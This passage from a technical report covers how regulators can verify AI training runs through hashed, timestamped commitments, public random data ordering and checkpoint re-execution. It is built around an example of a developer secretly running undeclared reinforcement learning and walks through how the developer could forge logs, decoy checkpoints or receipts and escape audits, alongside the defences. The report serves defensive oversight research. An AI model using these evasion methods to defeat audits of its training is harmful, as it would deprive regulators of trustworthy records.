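In the 60-day run, the developer would repeat the procedure every day. At the start of day 31, the public source issues a random value. The developer hashes it with the run's number and the date, uses the result to shuffle that day's 10,000 batches, and trains on them in that order. At the end of the day, it commits to the metrics, the data order and the ten checkpoints. Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the checkpoints depend on the order, and the developer cannot have computed them before the random value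 appeared. The recipient's receipt shows they existed by midnight, so the day's training must have happened between those two moments.

The old decoy no longer works because its checkpoints came from a different data order. The developer could attach the correct order to them, but re-execution would then produce different weights. The auditor can detect this only if its tolerance for hardware noise is small enough to tell two orders apart. To produce a convincing decoy, the developer would have to run 60,000 extra steps on the prescribed batches during days 31 to 36, alongside the secret reinforcement learning. Its record would still have a gap at the start of day 37, because the real run continues from weights that the decoy never reached.

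The developer must commit to the numbered dataset before the public value appears. If it knows the value first, it can arrange the numbering to suit itself. For example, a developer that knew the value would be 83 could give the number 40 to whichever batch it wanted to train on first.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) explains why an auditor should not let the developer freely choose the order of the training data. Someone can forge a record that ends at particular weights by constructing or rearranging batches so that each training step moves the model a little closer to those weights. Every step is genuine and would pass re-execution. If the dataset is fixed and the order depends on a random value, the forger cannot choose which batch comes next.

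### Committing to a plan before training

Shavit proposes that developers also commit to the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run) and the training batches by hashing them before training begins. In his design, the chip's firmware logs this hash, which shows that the plan came before any weights the chip logged later. The developer cannot invent a false plan that leads to those weights, because it does not yet know what they will be.

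In the running example, the developer would have committed before day 1 to 600,000 supervised steps on a specified list of batches. By the end of day 36, the real weights reflect 60,000 steps of reinforcement learning. To backfill, the developer would need to find a list of text batches that leads to those weights, but it had to commit to its list more than a month earlier. It can still claim to follow the plan while training differently, but the checkpoints would then not match the plan, and the developer could not change the plan to fit them.

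Such a plan might take the form of Akgül and colleagues' manifest, which covers the sources and licences of the data, the code that prepared it, the rule for selecting batches, and the optimizer settings. A notary can record hashes of the manifest, the dataset and the starting weights before training begins. Their system handles fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model by training a small set of added weights. A short fine-tuning job is easier to plan in full than a 60-day run, during which engineers may lower the learning rate, replace bad data or go back to an earlier checkpoint. A rule for long runs would have to allow amendments, each with its own dated commitment and applying only to later steps.

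This scheme is harder to apply when the developer declares that it is using reinforcement learning. Shavit says it is not obvious how to commit in advance to training data that does not exist yet, such as answers the model writes during training. A partial solution would be to commit beforehand to the prompts, the scoring program and the settings, and to let a public random value decide the order of the prompts. The developer could then commit to the answers and rewards at the end of each interval. This gap wouldn't help the developer in the example, because it declared the whole run supervised.

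The plan must also specify the starting weights. Choi and colleagues point out that a forger could otherwise claim that the model's final weights were its starting weights. A forger could also pick starting weights that look random but are close to the final weights, and statistical checks for randomness are too loose to rule this out. Shavit describes a related trick in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting where the last one ended. The developer in the example could say that one run finished on day 30 and a new one began on day 37 from fresh weights, which would leave days 31 to 36 out of the record.

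His remedy is to require developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator. An auditor can repeat the calculation and compare the results. No short seed would produce the weights of a model that had already been through 36 days of training. A developer who openly continues from an existing model would instead have to name the earlier run and the checkpoint the new run started from.

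### One numbered chain for each run

Everything so far assumes that the developer makes only one commitment per day. But it could timestamp both a true log and a false one on each of days 31 to 36, then choose later among 64 histories of those six days. This would need only twelve hashes, or 384 bytes. It could also commit to twenty false versions with slightly different loss curves and choose the one that best matched the finished model. Each version would have a genuine receipt with the correct date.

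A developer can also put two versions of a log into one Merkle tree and commit to both with a single root. The rule must therefore fix the tree's layout in advance, with a set number of places and one place for each record. An auditor who opens the line for step 305,000 can then use its path through the tree to check that it is in the place reserved for that step.

Across days, the developer can link its commitments into a chain:

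Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁, run number, n, Rₙ)

Here Rₙ is the Merkle root for day n, and C₀ is the commitment to the plan. The developer registers the run with the recipient before training starts, and the recipient accepts exactly one value for each n. If the value for day 32 is missing or arrives twice, the recipient notices without seeing any of the records. The developer should also sign each value so that it cannot later claim someone else sent the value.

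The toy function can show the effect of the links. In this simplified version, each value combines only the previous value and the day's root. The chain starts at 50, and the roots for the first three days are 28, 61 and 9. The developer later wants to replace the first root with 54, the root of the altered configuration in the earlier example.

| Day | Root | Original chain | Altered root | Altered chain |
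|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 34 | 54 | 12 |
| 2 | 61 | 21 | 61 | 67 |
| 3 | 9 | 74 | 9 | 96 |

The records for days 2 and 3 are the same in both versions, but their chain values differ. An auditor who has kept only the value from day 3 can therefore detect a change to day 1. The chain also proves the order of the commitments, even if the recipient's clock was wrong. Akgül and colleagues use a much finer chain, in which every training step produces a new value from the previous value, the weight change, the learning rate and a batch identifier.

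A chain does not show how much time passed between its links. A developer with 60 days of invented logs could compute all 60 commitments in one evening and send one each day. The fresh random value prevents this, because the developer cannot complete day 31's records until that day's random value exists.

The developer could also register the same run twice, send true records under one registration number and false ones under the other, and later describe the true series as an abandoned experiment. A recipient can limit this by requiring developers to account for every registered run, including abandoned ones, and by letting the auditor open records from any of them. If the developer registers the two series with different recipients, the recipients have to compare their lists of registered runs. Public logs have the same problem when an operator shows different histories to different people.

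### Keeping the evidence valid for years

The first two premises can weaken with age. An auditor may open a record several years after the run, and Gondrom and colleagues designed their standard for archives that keep some signed documents for 30 years or more. Their examples of algorithms with expiry dates include 1,024-bit RSA signatures, valid until 2008, and the hash function SHA-1, valid until 2010. The standard provides two kinds of renewal, depending on which part of the evidence is becoming unsafe.

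| What becomes unsafe | What a forger might do | How to renew the evidence | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signature on the receipt | Produce a receipt with a false past date | Timestamp the old receipt again with a stronger method | Anyone who holds the receipt |
| The hash function in the Merkle tree | Open an old commitment to a different file | Hash the original files again with a new function and timestamp the result | Whoever holds the files, usually only the developer |

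For the second kind, the holder computes a new value for each file:

h′ = H′( H′(d) ∥ H′(A) )

where H′ is the new hash function, d is the file and A is the file's entire series of earlier timestamps. For a training record, d has to include the salt, because the old commitment cannot be checked without it. The holder then builds a new tree from these values and has its root timestamped. Software for both kinds already exists. Bouncy Castle, a cryptography library, includes functions for each.

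A receipt has to be renewed with a new timestamp before forgers can imitate its original signature. After that, a new timestamp shows only that the receipt, genuine or forged, existed on the day of renewal.

A weakness in a hash function does not necessarily ruin old commitments immediately. An attack that finds some pair of files with the same hash does not let a developer replace a file it committed years ago, because the replacement would have to match one particular old hash, which is harder to achieve. But an auditor cannot know how long somebody has been aware of the attack. A developer that knew of it during the run could have prepared two files with the same hash and committed to both with that one hash. The auditor therefore has reason to want commitments renewed well before anyone publishes an attack.

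Unlike most clients of a timestamping service, a developer that has broken a rule would prefer that its evidence not last. The recipient can renew the receipts on its own, but it can't hash the files again because it doesn't have them. The procedure in the standard covers only files that are "still present and not deleted", so a developer could let the evidence lapse by doing nothing. A rule on training records would therefore have to require developers to keep the files and renew the hashes, or require the auditor to finish its checks within a few years.

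The joint statement of 5 December 2026 from Anthropic and OpenAI has made durability a more pressing question. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use. He declined to say which ones and said there was no immediate threat.

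The statement does not imply that anyone has broken SHA-256 or that existing commitments to training records are worthless. The two companies recommend moving to the new post-quantum standards, which replace methods for signatures and key exchange. This suggests that the weaknesses are in those kinds of methods and not in hash functions, although the statement does not confirm it. The companies also say that their findings do not affect the new standards. One of these, SLH-DSA, builds signatures from hash functions and can use SHA-256, so the claim is some reassurance about SHA-256. It is not conclusive, because commitments require that collisions be infeasible to find, while SLH-DSA could remain secure even if someone learned to find them.

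Signed receipts are more exposed because outsiders cannot name a date before which all of them are safe. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, and they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. If the weaknesses affect a timestamping service's signature method, someone else may have found them earlier and could have forged receipts.

The damage this would do depends on what the recipient has kept. Suppose the developer in the example forges a receipt dated day 31 for a log it wrote a year later. If the auditor has nothing to compare it with, the forgery succeeds. If a regulator has kept its own list of the commitments it received, the forged one will not be on it, and the regulator can trust that list without a signature. Receipts in a published chain have similar protection because many people hold copies of the chain. A developer that relies only on signed receipts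 should renew them now with a post-quantum signature.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, while the British timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Newer signature methods can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. In December, NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advised organisations that cryptography is now developing faster than they are used to. A recipient can record which algorithms each commitment and receipt used, so that it knows which commitments and receipts to renew when another weakness is found.

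## How often to commit, how finely, and at what cost

A developer that commits to its training record has to choose how often to send a Merkle root and how finely to divide the data under it. The two choices are independent, since a monthly root could cover millions of separate log lines and an hourly root could cover a single large file. Sending roots more often reduces how much of the record the developer can still rewrite at any moment, and dividing the data more finely reduces how much it has to reveal when an auditor asks to see part of it.

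### How long the record stays open

The developer can change anything it has recorded since it last sent a root. Four possible intervals between roots compare as follows for the 60-day run, at 10,000 steps a day.

| Interval | Most steps open to rewriting | Roots in 60 days | Bytes sent | Do days 31–36 fit inside one interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | About 417 | 1,440 | 46,080 | No |
| Day | 10,000 | 60 | 1,920 | No |
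| Week | 70,000 | 9 | 288 | No, but six days starting on day 29 or 30 would |
| Month (30 days) | 300,000 | 2 | 64 | Yes |

Monthly commitments would be almost useless here. The secret reinforcement learning runs from day 31, the first day of the second month, to day 36, so the developer has another 24 days to replace those records before it commits to any of them. With weekly commitments, the fifth week ends on day 35, so the developer has to commit to the records from the first five days before the sixth begins. But the developer knows the schedule, and could start on day 29 or 30 instead so that all six days fall within the same week.

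A short interval between commitments helps most against a developer that decides to lie only after the training has happened. Suppose the engineers log the reinforcement learning honestly, and on day 40 the company's lawyers notice that the run has exceeded the 5% limit. With daily commitments, it is too late to change any of the 60,000 steps. With weekly commitments, only the 10,000 steps from day 36 are still uncommitted, and hiding them would leave 50,000 on record against a limit of 30,000. With monthly commitments, the company can still erase all 60,000.

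A developer that changes its mind can therefore hide a violation only if all the excess steps came after the last root. The excess here is 30,000 steps, or three days of training, so a daily root is frequent enough. If a developer went over the limit by 5,000 steps in one day, it could erase them before midnight under a daily schedule, but not under an hourly one.

If the developer planned the lie from the start, it can have a false record ready at every deadline. A shorter interval increases the computing power this takes, up to a point. To pass re-execution, the false record needs decoy checkpoints trained in the data order set by each interval's public random value. With monthly commitments, the developer has 30 days to compute 60,000 decoy steps, or 2,000 a day, which takes a fifth of the real run's computing power. With daily commitments, it has to compute 10,000 a day, which takes a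 second cluster as large as the first. Hourly commitments would not require more computing power, because 417 steps an hour is the same speed. At any interval, the decoy would still leave a gap at the start of day 37.

With hourly roots, brief outages would also cause more missed deadlines, and most roots would cover only log lines, because the developer saves a checkpoint every 2.4 hours. A daily root seems a sensible default for supervised training. The developer should send one even when nothing has happened, because otherwise the recipient cannot tell a pause from a withheld record. SNIA's *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), a set of slides from a storage-industry association, lists pausing and resuming among the ordinary uses of checkpoints.

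### How small the units should be

A developer can divide a day's log into 10,000 lines and still send only one 32-byte Merkle root. Opening one line takes only 14 hashes. If the developer hashed the day's log as a single file instead, an auditor who wanted to check one line would have to see the other 9,999 as well.

Small units also help an auditor who checks random samples. Cankaya gives the usual formula. If a share p of the units is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false unit is

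P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula for the number of checks depends on the fraction of units that are false, not on the size of the run. A 95% chance of finding a false unit takes about 300 checks if 1% of units are false, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. In the running example, 10% of the training is false, so 29 checks are enough.

The work involved in those 29 checks depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. If the developer saves one every 1,000 steps, the auditor has to re-execute 29,000 steps, nearly 5% of the run. Saving one every 100 steps would reduce that to 2,900, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints.

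Choi and colleagues suggest a way to get closely spaced checkpoints only where the auditor needs them. The auditor picks a stretch of training, and the developer reruns it on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often. The auditor then re-executes one of the short segments between the new checkpoints. The developer should commit to these checkpoints before it learns which segment the auditor will check. The developer could still put the whole discrepancy into one segment and hope the auditor picks another, so the auditor should also look for unusually large weight changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

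A checkpoint needs smaller units for a different reason. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one, so hashing a single long file uses only one processor core. With a Merkle tree over the file, many cores can hash different parts at once. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system for signing models and datasets, divides a model into blocks of 8,192 bytes. A 5.6-terabyte checkpoint would have 684 million such blocks, and proving that one belongs to the tree would take 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

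Their system can also produce a separate hash for each layer of the model. An auditor could use these to confirm that a developer fine-tuned some layers and left the rest unchanged. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a simpler tool, a library that hashes model files whole or in shards and lists the hashes in one manifest.

### What each unit should hold

For supervised training, the developer could divide each day's record like this:

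| Unit | Contents | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Step number, time, training method, loss, gradient norm, learning rate, salted hash of the batch | 10,000 |
| Checkpoint | Weights, optimizer state, state of the random-number generators, position in the data | 10 |
| Configuration | Settings, code and software versions, type of chip, division of work among the chips | 1, plus one for each change |
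| Event | Restart, rollback, pause or correction | As they occur |

The step unit contains only a hash of the batch, so the developer can open it without revealing the training text. A tree of 14 levels holds up to 16,384 units, so the whole day's units fit into one tree.

The configuration must be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the computation. Cankaya lists what is needed to repeat a model's output exactly: the type of chip, the exact weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the number of inputs that the chips process together. Only the number of inputs changes while a finished model is running. During reinforcement learning the weights also change, so the developer would need to log both the weights and the number of inputs whenever the model writes answers.

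Engineers may also add data during a run. Choi and colleagues compute the random seed that shuffles a dataset from the hashes of its examples, so changing a single example changes the whole order. The developer computes a new seed for each instalment of data. Each instalment must be large enough to have many possible orders. Four batches have only 24, so a developer could keep making tiny changes to one example until it got the order it wanted.

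### Reinforcement-learning records

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their seeding method does not extend to reinforcement learning. Even if the developer has committed to the prompts and the scoring program in advance, it has not committed to the answers and rewards until it sends the root at the end of the interval.

The unit committed for one step of reinforcement learning should include the prompts, every answer the model wrote, the reward for each answer, and the version of the environment. The environment is the program in which the model acts, such as a set of coding tasks with automatic tests. If engineers change a test halfway through the run, the same answer can earn a different reward, and an auditor without the right version cannot recompute the score. If another model does the scoring, the developer has to commit to that model's weights as well. If the environment contacts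 outside services, the unit should include their replies, since an auditor may not get the same ones later.

The developer also has to record which version of the weights produced each answer. Some systems avoid leaving chips idle by generating answers with weights that are a few training steps old, and an auditor who regenerated the answers with the latest weights would get different text.

The sampled answers take up little space compared with the checkpoints. If each step uses 1,000 answers of 4,000 tokens, stored at four bytes a token, the answers would take 16 megabytes a step. Over 60,000 steps they would take 960 gigabytes, less than a fifth of one 5.6-terabyte checkpoint. Saving storage is therefore no reason to discard the answers that earned low rewards.

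Until the next root is due, a dishonest developer can replace the answers that would cause trouble. To limit this, a rule could require hourly roots during declared reinforcement learning and daily roots otherwise. The 23 extra roots a day would total 736 bytes.

### Restarts and rollbacks

Meta reported 419 failures in 54 days (7.76 a day) while training its Llama 3 models on 16,000 chips, according to MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. At that rate, the 60-day run would have about 466 failures. After each one, the developer has to restore the most recent checkpoint and repeat the lost work (StorageNewsletter, 2025).

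With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, each failure would waste about 500 steps, or 233,000 over the run. A developer at this scale would therefore save temporary checkpoints much more often. Under the model that MLCommons uses, a run on 16,000 chips should save 155 a day, or one every 9.3 minutes. In practice, developers can save them less often. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, from the storage company VAST Data, mentions an 800-billion-parameter run that saved one every 40 minutes. Slides from Future of Memory and Storage, an industry conference, describe checkpoints for crash recovery as short-lived and frequently overwritten. The ten checkpoints a day in the example are the ones the developer keeps.

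When a developer restarts training from a checkpoint, it may repeat steps it has already logged. For example, if training fails at step 115,640 and the developer goes back to the checkpoint at step 115,000, it will run the 640 steps in between twice. A dishonest developer could then leave out whichever version it wants to hide. To prevent this, the developer can give every log entry a serial number that it never reuses.

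| Serial number | Step | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 115,000 | 115,000 | Training; checkpoint saved |
| 115,001–115,640 | 115,001–115,640 | Training, later abandoned |
| 115,641 | None | Restart after a chip failure, with the hash of the restored checkpoint |
| 115,642 onwards | 115,001 onwards | Training |

The developer commits to both versions of the 640 repeated steps. The two versions should have nearly the same losses because they use the same data and starting weights. With hundreds of repeats, an auditor could see how much the hardware noise varies and use that to help decide how large a difference to accept when re-executing other parts of the run.

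If the developer restarts from a temporary checkpoint, it should log that checkpoint's hash but does not have to keep the file. Loading a saved state does not change it, so the auditor can re-execute training from the last permanent checkpoint through the restart.

A rollback is a deliberate return to an earlier checkpoint, perhaps because the loss has jumped or the engineers have found bad data. The engineers often change a setting or skip some batches before continuing, and the event unit has to include those changes. The developer must also commit to a record of the rollback in the interval when it happens. Otherwise the developer in the example could claim on day 50 that it had abandoned everything from days 31 to 36 and resumed from the last checkpoint of day 30.

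The developer could also make this false claim promptly, on day 37. But the real training continued from the weights that reinforcement learning had produced, so rerunning training from the day 30 checkpoint would not reproduce the next checkpoint in the record. An auditor should therefore always check the first stretch after a rollback, in addition to its random sample. To correct a mistake in the log, the developer should add a new entry and leave the original in place.

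### Random timing

A fixed schedule makes a missing root obvious, but it also gives a dishonest developer time to prepare, which is why Shavit's chip firmware would copy the weights at random moments. His illustrative rate is 0.1 copies per chip per day, or one every ten days on average. The chance that a given chip makes at least one copy in T days is

1 − e^(−0.1T)

The chance that a given chip makes at least one copy is 95% over 30 days but only 45% over six. If the run in the example used 16,000 chips, though, they would make about 9,600 copies during the six days of reinforcement learning. An inspector who picked five of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one copy from those days.

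The rate is low because each copy interrupts training, and in a synchronised run all the other chips may have to wait for the one that has stopped. At Shavit's rate, 16,000 chips would cause 1,600 interruptions a day, or one every 54 seconds. If each stopped the whole cluster for one second, the run would lose 1.9% of its time. Keeping the loss under 1% would require pauses of about half a second. Shavit recommends the lowest rate that reliably detects a large run. He also considers having a central server order fewer copies, but a developer might swap the weights before passing the order on to the chip.

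A recipient could use part of this idea without special firmware. It could ask the developer at unpredictable moments to commit to its current weights within fifteen minutes. The developer could still hash false weights, but it would need to keep a decoy run up to date at all times to make them convincing.

### What the timing reveals

Salts hide the contents of the records, but the recipient can still see when each commitment arrives. If the developer sent a root after every 1,000 steps, one would normally arrive every 2.4 hours, and the recipient could work out the speed of training. If the run switched to reinforcement learning on day 31 and those steps took three times as long as supervised ones, the gap would grow to 7.2 hours. A regulator would welcome this information, but on a public log, competitors could also use it to learn about the developer's methods and hardware failures.

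Sending roots at fixed times of day avoids this problem. Cankaya, whose network taps could leak information in a similar way, suggests sending hashes in batches or at random times. Random delays work less well for a daily root, because a recipient could not easily tell a delay from a missed deadline. The developer should also fill unused places in the tree with random values. Otherwise the number of hashes needed to open a record would show roughly how many steps the developer completed that day.

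To hide from the public when each run starts and ends, a company with several runs could combine their roots into one company-wide root each day and privately give the regulator each run's series of roots.

### The cost of hashing

A checkpoint of a model with 400 billion parameters (weights) takes up about 14 bytes per parameter: two for the weight as the chips use it, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. That makes 5.6 terabytes per checkpoint and 3.36 petabytes for all 600.

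Published sizes are close to this. MLCommons gives 105 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, 912 gigabytes for 70 billion and 5.29 terabytes for 405 billion, or about 13 bytes per parameter. For a trillion parameters, MLCommons gives 15 terabytes, while *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre* (Wilson and De Salvador, 2026) gives 18 terabytes for the same benchmark. Part of the difference may come from how the model's size is labelled, since StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* lists the largest model in the latest round at 1.25 trillion parameters.

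Spoczynski and Melara (2025) write in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that computing the SHA-256 hash of a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. If it takes 200 seconds, the speed is half a gigabyte a second, and hashing one of this run's checkpoints would take 3.1 hours. Ten would take 31 hours, so a single processor core could not keep up with the run.

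Hashing a checkpoint takes less time if many processes share the work. In the MLCommons benchmark, 512 processes together save the checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model. If each one hashed its own share of about 11 gigabytes, the hashing would take 22 seconds. The CPUs could do this from the saved copy while the AI chips went on training.

Hashing for the whole run would take 1,867 core-hours, or $93 at an assumed price of five cents per core-hour. The commitment interval does not affect this cost, because the developer hashes each file once however often it sends a root. Renewing the commitments later with a stronger hash function would cost about the same, plus the cost of reading the files back from storage.

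Hashing is faster on the AI chips themselves than on an ordinary processor. In tests on a graphics chip, Gan and Ghodsi's quickest method was mostly 11 to 269 times as fast. The gain was smaller for SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it. This speed would matter for Shavit's design, in which chips have to stop training while they hash, but a developer that commits only to saved checkpoints does not need it.

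Saving the checkpoints also takes time, but the developer would have to save them anyway. According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*, its system can write a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in under ten seconds. Even if training stopped for ten seconds for each one, ten checkpoints a day would take up about 0.1% of the run's time.

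### The cost of keeping the records

The developer has to keep the files so that it can open them later. Suppose storage costs $20 per terabyte per month if the files must be ready for use, and $2 in a slow archive. Suppose also that the run uses 16,000 chips for a total of 23 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, training costs $46 million. These prices are round-number assumptions, and the percentages below would change with them.

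Keeping all 600 checkpoints for a year would cost $806,000 (1.75% of the training bill) in readily accessible storage, or $81,000 (0.18%) in archival storage. The rest of the record adds little to the storage needed. All 600,000 log lines, at 200 bytes each, take up 120 megabytes. The training text, at 8 million tokens a batch and four bytes a token, takes up 19 terabytes, about as much as three or four checkpoints.

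The developer could save money by deleting most of the checkpoints early. Once the developer has committed to the whole run, the auditor could immediately choose the 29 stretches it wants to re-execute. The developer would then need to keep only the checkpoints at the two ends of each stretch, at most 58 files or 325 terabytes. Keeping every checkpoint in ready storage for one month and the selected ones for another eleven would cost $139,000. But nobody could re-execute any other stretch after the deletion, even if a whistleblower came forward six months later.

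The developer could also shrink each file to a seventh of its size by keeping only the two-byte weights, but an auditor needs the discarded optimizer state to restart training accurately. Alternatively, the developer could delete a checkpoint and recreate it on request by repeating the training. This works only if the repetition is exact to the last bit, because even slight hardware noise would change the hash.

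### The cost of an audit

Re-execution is by far the largest expense. Training for 600,000 steps costs $46 million, or about $77 per step, so re-executing 29 stretches of 1,000 steps costs $2.2 million, or 4.8% of the training cost.

The developer can reduce this by keeping more checkpoints, which makes each stretch shorter. If it keeps one every k steps, the combined cost in dollars of a year's ready storage and the audit is

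cost(k) = 806,400,000/k + 2,227k

The first term falls as the checkpoints get further apart, and the second rises. Their total is lowest at a spacing of about 600 steps, where it is $2.7 million, or 5.8% of the training bill. With archive storage, the first term is a tenth as large, so the best spacing is about 190 steps and the total is about $850,000, or 1.8%, excluding any retrieval fees. That is one checkpoint every 27 minutes, which is more often than in the run VAST Data describes but much less often than MLCommons recommends for crash recovery.

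The auditor could run cheaper tests first, then re-execute only the stretches that look suspicious. Choi and colleagues propose checks that measure the model's loss on 1% of the training examples at successive checkpoints. They put the computation needed for their new checks at 1.3% of that used in the original training, which would cost about $600,000 here.

| Item, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps | Cost | Share of training bill |
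|---|---|---|
| Hashing all checkpoints | $93 | 0.0002% |
| Keeping them for a year in an archive | $81,000 | 0.18% |
| Keeping them for a year in ready storage | $806,000 | 1.75% |
| Cheaper tests on every stretch | $600,000 | 1.3% |
| Re-executing 29 stretches | $2.2 million | 4.8% |

Shavit argues that developers would accept a 1% overhead on training spending much more readily than a 20% one. He adds that in arms control, the strictest verification measures may make countries less likely to comply. Cankaya expects that a verification system would have to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya's percentages are only roughly comparable with the table because they are based on the price of the hardware, not the cost of one run.

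Committing to the record and archiving it fit easily within a 1% budget. Adding the full audit brings the total to about 5%, which is within Cankaya's upper limit but well above the ideal. These figures leave out the secure facilities for a confidential audit, the overheads measured in prototypes, and the cost of running a public log.

To keep the cost near 1%, an auditor could re-execute just five stretches, which would cost 0.8% and have a 41% chance of catching the developer in the example. It could also fully audit one in ten runs, choosing them at random after the developers have committed to their records. The average cost per run would then be below 0.7%, including the archive, but a dishonest developer would have roughly a nine-in-ten chance of escaping. A regulator might prefer to do a small audit of every run and a full audit only of runs it has reason to suspect. The developer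 would then have to keep all of its checkpoints until the regulator has decided whether to do a full audit.

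## Experiments that commit and re-check training runs

Researchers have tested re-execution on real training runs since 2021, mostly with small models. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for a model's owner to prove that it had done the training, for example after someone stole the weights. The owner keeps its checkpoints and a list of the batches it used between them, and a verifier re-executes the training between some of the checkpoints. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log by working backwards from the final weights would take at least as much computation as honest training, but later researchers produced false logs that passed the check and took less computation.

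Choi and colleagues tested several forgeries on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. Their loss test takes little compute. It works because a model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades only gradually. In one forgery, they joined the first part of one run to the last part of another. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the checkpoints after the join showed no advantage on the data from before it.

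In the 60-day example, the model never trained on the text batches that the developer declares for days 31 to 36, so the loss test should flag those days without any re-execution. The developer could evade the test by training on the declared batches as well as running its secret reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues tested a similar trick by adding undeclared data to one stretch of training. The loss test missed it, because a verifier can test only the texts it knows about. Re-execution revealed it, even when they added only 5% more data from a different source.

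### Why honest re-execution gives different weights

An auditor that faithfully repeats a stretch of training will usually not get exactly the recorded weights. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

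A graphics chip (GPU) splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. The order of the additions depends on how many processing units the chip has, how the software divides the work and how long each thread waits for data from memory. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same model on three types of NVIDIA chip. The weights differed even with the same software version, the same random seed and the library's deterministic settings switched on. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), even a single chip can give different results if it schedules the work differently.

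These differences grow over a long run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a team repeated the published training of a 150-million-parameter language model. They expected the new model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to stay within 1% of the original's. The largest gap was 4.7% at step 10,000 and 2.0% at the end. The team then trained a second copy for 7,500 steps with the same seed, code and settings as the first. The two copies differed from each other about as much as the first did from the original, so a missing setting probably didn't cause the gap.

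For this reason, an auditor starts from a committed checkpoint and repeats only a short stretch, which leaves little time for differences to build up. It can then compare the remaining error with the distance the weights moved:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w and w′ are the committed checkpoints at the start and end of the stretch, ŵ is the auditor's own result, and the double bars mean distance. The auditor accepts the stretch if e is below a chosen tolerance. If the weights move 10 units between w and w′, and ŵ is 0.02 units from w′, then e is 0.002.

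The undeclared reinforcement learning in the 60-day example should give a far larger error. Suppose the declared supervised steps would have moved the weights 10 units, but the reinforcement learning moved them 4 units in an unrelated direction. With billions of weights, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the distance between the end points is √(10² + 4²) = 10.8 and the error e is 1.08, which would exceed even a loose tolerance. But if the developer trained on the declared batches and mixed in a little reinforcement learning, the error would be much smaller and could be indistinguishable from noise.

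An honest developer would also fail re-execution of any stretch of training in which a machine made unnoticed arithmetic errors. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a machine that silently produced wrong arithmetic during a training run, with gradient norms peaking at about a million. The developer uses hash checks to find such faults, so at least one company already computes hashes during training for its own benefit.

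### Removing the noise

Developers can avoid most of the noise by fixing the order of the additions. In ordinary software, many parts of a chip add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. For its large language model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave each part its own total and then combined the totals in a fixed order. The company made all of training reproducible to the last bit and described the loss of speed as minimal.

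Other attempts have slowed computation more. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a rewrite that slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives a 61.5% loss of throughput for one early system that generates text reproducibly. Another team later reduced that loss to about 34%. DeepSeek's experience suggests that a large developer willing to write its own low-level software can achieve reproducibility with much less slowdown.

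If training were exactly reproducible, the auditor would not need a tolerance. It could hash its own result and compare that with the committed hash, and any undeclared change, however small, would show up. The auditor would probably still need the same type of chip as the developer, because in the tests by Srivastava and colleagues, the results from the three chips did not match even with deterministic settings.

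Their own method works across different chips. The trainer computes at a higher precision than it needs and rounds after each intermediate step. Rounding removes most of the differences between chips, but sometimes two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded the results near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. This produced identical weights on all three chips for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

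With identical weights, the auditor and the trainer can each build a Merkle tree over their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. For the 600 checkpoints in the 60-day run, they would need about ten comparisons to find the first checkpoint of day 31. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run to build its tree, so this method suits a dispute over a small model better than a routine inspection of a large one.

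### SciCheck and its 1,620 training runs

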